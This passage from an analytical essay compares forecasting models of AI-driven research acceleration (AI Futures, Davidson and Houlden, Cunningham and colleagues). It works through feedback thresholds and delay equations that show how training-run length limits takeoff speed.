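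A company could finish only two consecutive three-month training runs in eight months. Six years of progress at recent rates is about a millionfold increase in effective compute, so each run would have to bring a thousandfold increase, unless runs were much shorter or the fast loops produced very large gains. Any of these might be possible, but the forecast depends on at least one of them.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes a new three-stage model that the forecasters behind AI 2027 published in December 2025. The first stage ends when AI can do all of a company's coding. To estimate when this will happen, the forecasters extrapolate METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, adjusting for changes in compute, labour and AI's own help with research. The second stage ends when AI also matches the best human researchers in *research taste*, the ability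 to choose research directions, select experiments and learn from the results. In the third, AI improves itself without needing human researchers.

Automated coding lets a company set up experiments faster, but the company soon runs short of chips to run them on. Better taste gets more out of each experiment. In this model, the fastest takeoffs therefore usually come from better taste alone, without further improvements in coding or more compute. They happen if AI's taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find.

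In the model, Amdahl's law limits the speedup from automating coding, but better choices of experiment may offer a way around that limit. It is unclear from the published overview whether taste can improve without a new training run. A company can give an AI better tools within hours, but taste probably depends more on the trained model. If so, a three-month wait would slow the feedback that matters most in these simulations.

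The simulations range from a takeoff within months of full research automation to one that stalls until the company gets more compute. With Eli Lifland's inputs, the model gives a 26% chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance in under three years. His own forecasts are higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out automation of chip-making and the wider economy, and because researchers with abundant AI labour could switch to projects that need less compute.

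The new model's forecast for full automation of coding is about three to five years later than the earlier model's, mostly because the forecasters now expect smaller speedups before that point. Daniel Kokotajlo calls the new model the best available model of an intelligence explosion, but he trusts its forecasts of takeoff speed less than its forecasts of when AI will reach the milestones before takeoff.

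### The models side by side

| Model | Does a training run take time? | When does better software reach the AI researchers? | Does compute limit experiments? | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | No | At the next step of the simulation | Yes, but compute grows | Median of 2.9 years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks |
| GATE | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Artificial general intelligence in 2034 |
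| AI 2027 | Not separately | Unclear | Yes, within the multipliers | 13 months from superhuman coder to superintelligence |
| Davidson and Houlden, main version | Only through the starting speed | Immediately | Yes, but without a ceiling | 57% chance of three years' progress in one |
| Davidson and Houlden, with retraining | Yes, but runs shorten as progress speeds up | After retraining | Yes, but without a ceiling | Almost the same |
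| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | 26% chance of superintelligence within a year of automated coding |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2026 | No | Immediately | It can | Acceleration needs 15% more research productivity per index point; the current estimate is 9% |

These results cover different periods. Davidson's 2.9-year period ends when AI can do every cognitive task. Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts when AI can do all AI research, which would probably happen earlier. AI 2027's 13-month period starts with an AI that is superhuman at coding but may still lag in research taste. A forecaster could therefore accept both Davidson's 2.9 years and AI 2027's 13 months without contradiction.

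Agreement between the models would also be weak evidence that training runs don't matter, because most of the models don't test this. The retraining version tests it only for companies that can keep shortening their runs.

### Is the feedback strong enough today?

Cunningham and colleagues' 15% threshold, mentioned earlier, comes from a general condition for self-sustaining acceleration. The condition uses elasticities in the general sense of the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%.

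Better algorithms affect the rate of further improvement in two ways. They make new improvements harder or easier to find, and they make AI more capable of finding them. Let *a* be the elasticity for the first effect. For the second, let *b* be how strongly AI capability raises the rate of improvement and *c* how strongly better algorithms raise capability. Progress accelerates if

a + b × c > 1

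In an illustrative case where a is 0.5, b is 0.2 and c is 2, the total is 0.9 and growth gradually slows. If b rises to 0.3, the total is 1.1 and growth speeds up.

To compare this condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it as a requirement that the product of three quantities exceed 1: the return on research, the effect of AI capability on research effort, and the effect of better algorithms on capability.

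They estimate the return by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which ten times as much effective compute adds about 15 points. On the scale they use, this gives an elasticity of 6.5. If *x* is the proportional increase in research effort from one more index point, the condition becomes

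1 × x × 6.5 > 1

so x must be at least 0.15, or about 15%. For instance, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. To meet the condition, adopting the newer model would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

The 9% estimate of actual progress comes from the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in a company survey. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code and studies had not clearly shown any gain. Claude's index score rose by 16 points from then to Opus 4.8. Spread evenly over those 16 points, a fourfold gain is a factor of 4^(1/16) per point, or about 9%. At 15% per point, the gain would have been about ninefold.

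The 9% average is probably too high because, as discussed earlier, the survey likely overstates how much faster research as a whole has become. But feedback today could be stronger than the average. If productivity rose 1.5-fold over the first eight points and 2.7-fold over the last eight, the total would still be fourfold, but the recent gain would be 13% per point.

The threshold is uncertain too, because estimates of algorithmic progress vary. Cunningham and colleagues cite one of 3 times a year for pretraining alone, and others of 3.5 and 10 times a year when later stages of training count as well. Putting these into their condition gives quite different answers:

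| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research inputs | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3× | 15% |
| 3.5× | 3× | 13% |
| 10× | 3× | 7% |
| 3× | 5× | 23% |

With 10-fold progress, the 9% estimate would already be above the threshold. The last row shows the result if research inputs grew faster than the paper assumes. This is possible, because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" in a METR note and intend it as a first draft. They say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

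The condition could be met at first and stop holding later. The effect of AI capability on research could weaken as human labour, data or compute for experiments became scarce. Progress could also accelerate only in the narrow abilities that help AI optimise algorithms, while abilities useful in the wider economy improved more slowly. On the other hand, more capable AI could bring in money for more chips, a feedback loop that the 15% threshold does not include.

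This model assumes that training takes no time, so better algorithms raise AI capability immediately. Adding a fixed training delay would not change the 15% threshold, because the total feedback would still have to exceed 1 for growth to keep speeding up. But the delay would affect how quickly growth sped up.

### What a delay does to growth

The delay equation used earlier to compare parallel runs can also show what happens when research gets faster. With A for algorithmic efficiency and L for the length of a training run in years, it becomes

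dA/dt = rA(t − L)

The constant *r* is the growth rate there would be if new algorithms reached the AI researchers immediately. When A grows at a steady rate g, its value L years ago was smaller by a factor of e^(−gL). The growth rate must therefore satisfy

g = r e^(−gL)

If efficiency would double every month without a delay, r is about 8.3 a year. With a three-month run, L is 0.25 and g is about 3.5, so efficiency doubles every 2.4 months. This is slightly faster than the 2.6 months calculated earlier for three staggered runs, because here new models arrive continuously and the newest model's algorithms are never more than three months old.

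The next table makes research faster while the run stays at three months. The last column gives the speedup from Amdahl's law if research originally took 75% of the cycle:

| Research speed | Doubling time without delay | Doubling time with delay | Growth rate g | Speedup in growth | Speedup under Amdahl's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 30 days | 73 days | 3.5 | 1× | 1× |
| 10× | 3 days | 28 days | 8.9 | 2.6× | 3.1× |
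| 100× | 7 hours | 16 days | 15.8 | 4.5× | 3.9× |
| 1,000× | 44 minutes | 11 days | 23.5 | 6.7× | 4.0× |
| Unlimited | None | None | No limit | No limit | 4× |

With the delay, making research ten times faster raises the growth rate only 2.6-fold, less than Amdahl's law would allow, because faster progress also makes the AI doing the research more out of date. At the original speed, the company's newest algorithms are 2.4 times as efficient as those used to build that AI. At ten times the speed, they are 9.3 times as efficient.

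But Amdahl's Law sets a fixed ceiling only on the number of cycles. Each new model includes every improvement found since the previous run started, so faster research makes each model a bigger advance even if the run takes just as long.

Fast loops soften the limit further. Suppose that each time efficiency doubles, half the effect on AI researchers comes immediately, through better prompts, better tools and further training, and the other half comes only with a new model. In the equation, this is the same as halving the delay, so efficiency would double every 54 days instead of every 73.

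The delay equation does not account for improvements getting harder to find. Burtsev's model does, and its growth rate has a maximum that faster research cannot raise. The delay equation therefore gives more optimistic predictions than Burtsev's model when research is very fast.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how much a fixed training run could slow progress in Davidson and Houlden's median case. In their model, halving AI researchers' productivity slows progress by only about 19%, because labour is only one input and has diminishing returns. If the return on research is 1, the pace would stay at 8 times the old one without a delay, but would settle at about 3.7 times if every improvement had to wait for a three-month run. A year at that slower pace would bring just under two years of AI progress instead of four.

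This calculation may count some of the training time twice, since Davidson and Houlden say their starting speed already includes it. It also ignores the fast loops. A fixed three-month run would therefore probably cut their forecast by less than half, but the effect could be much larger than the one or two percentage points in their own retraining version.
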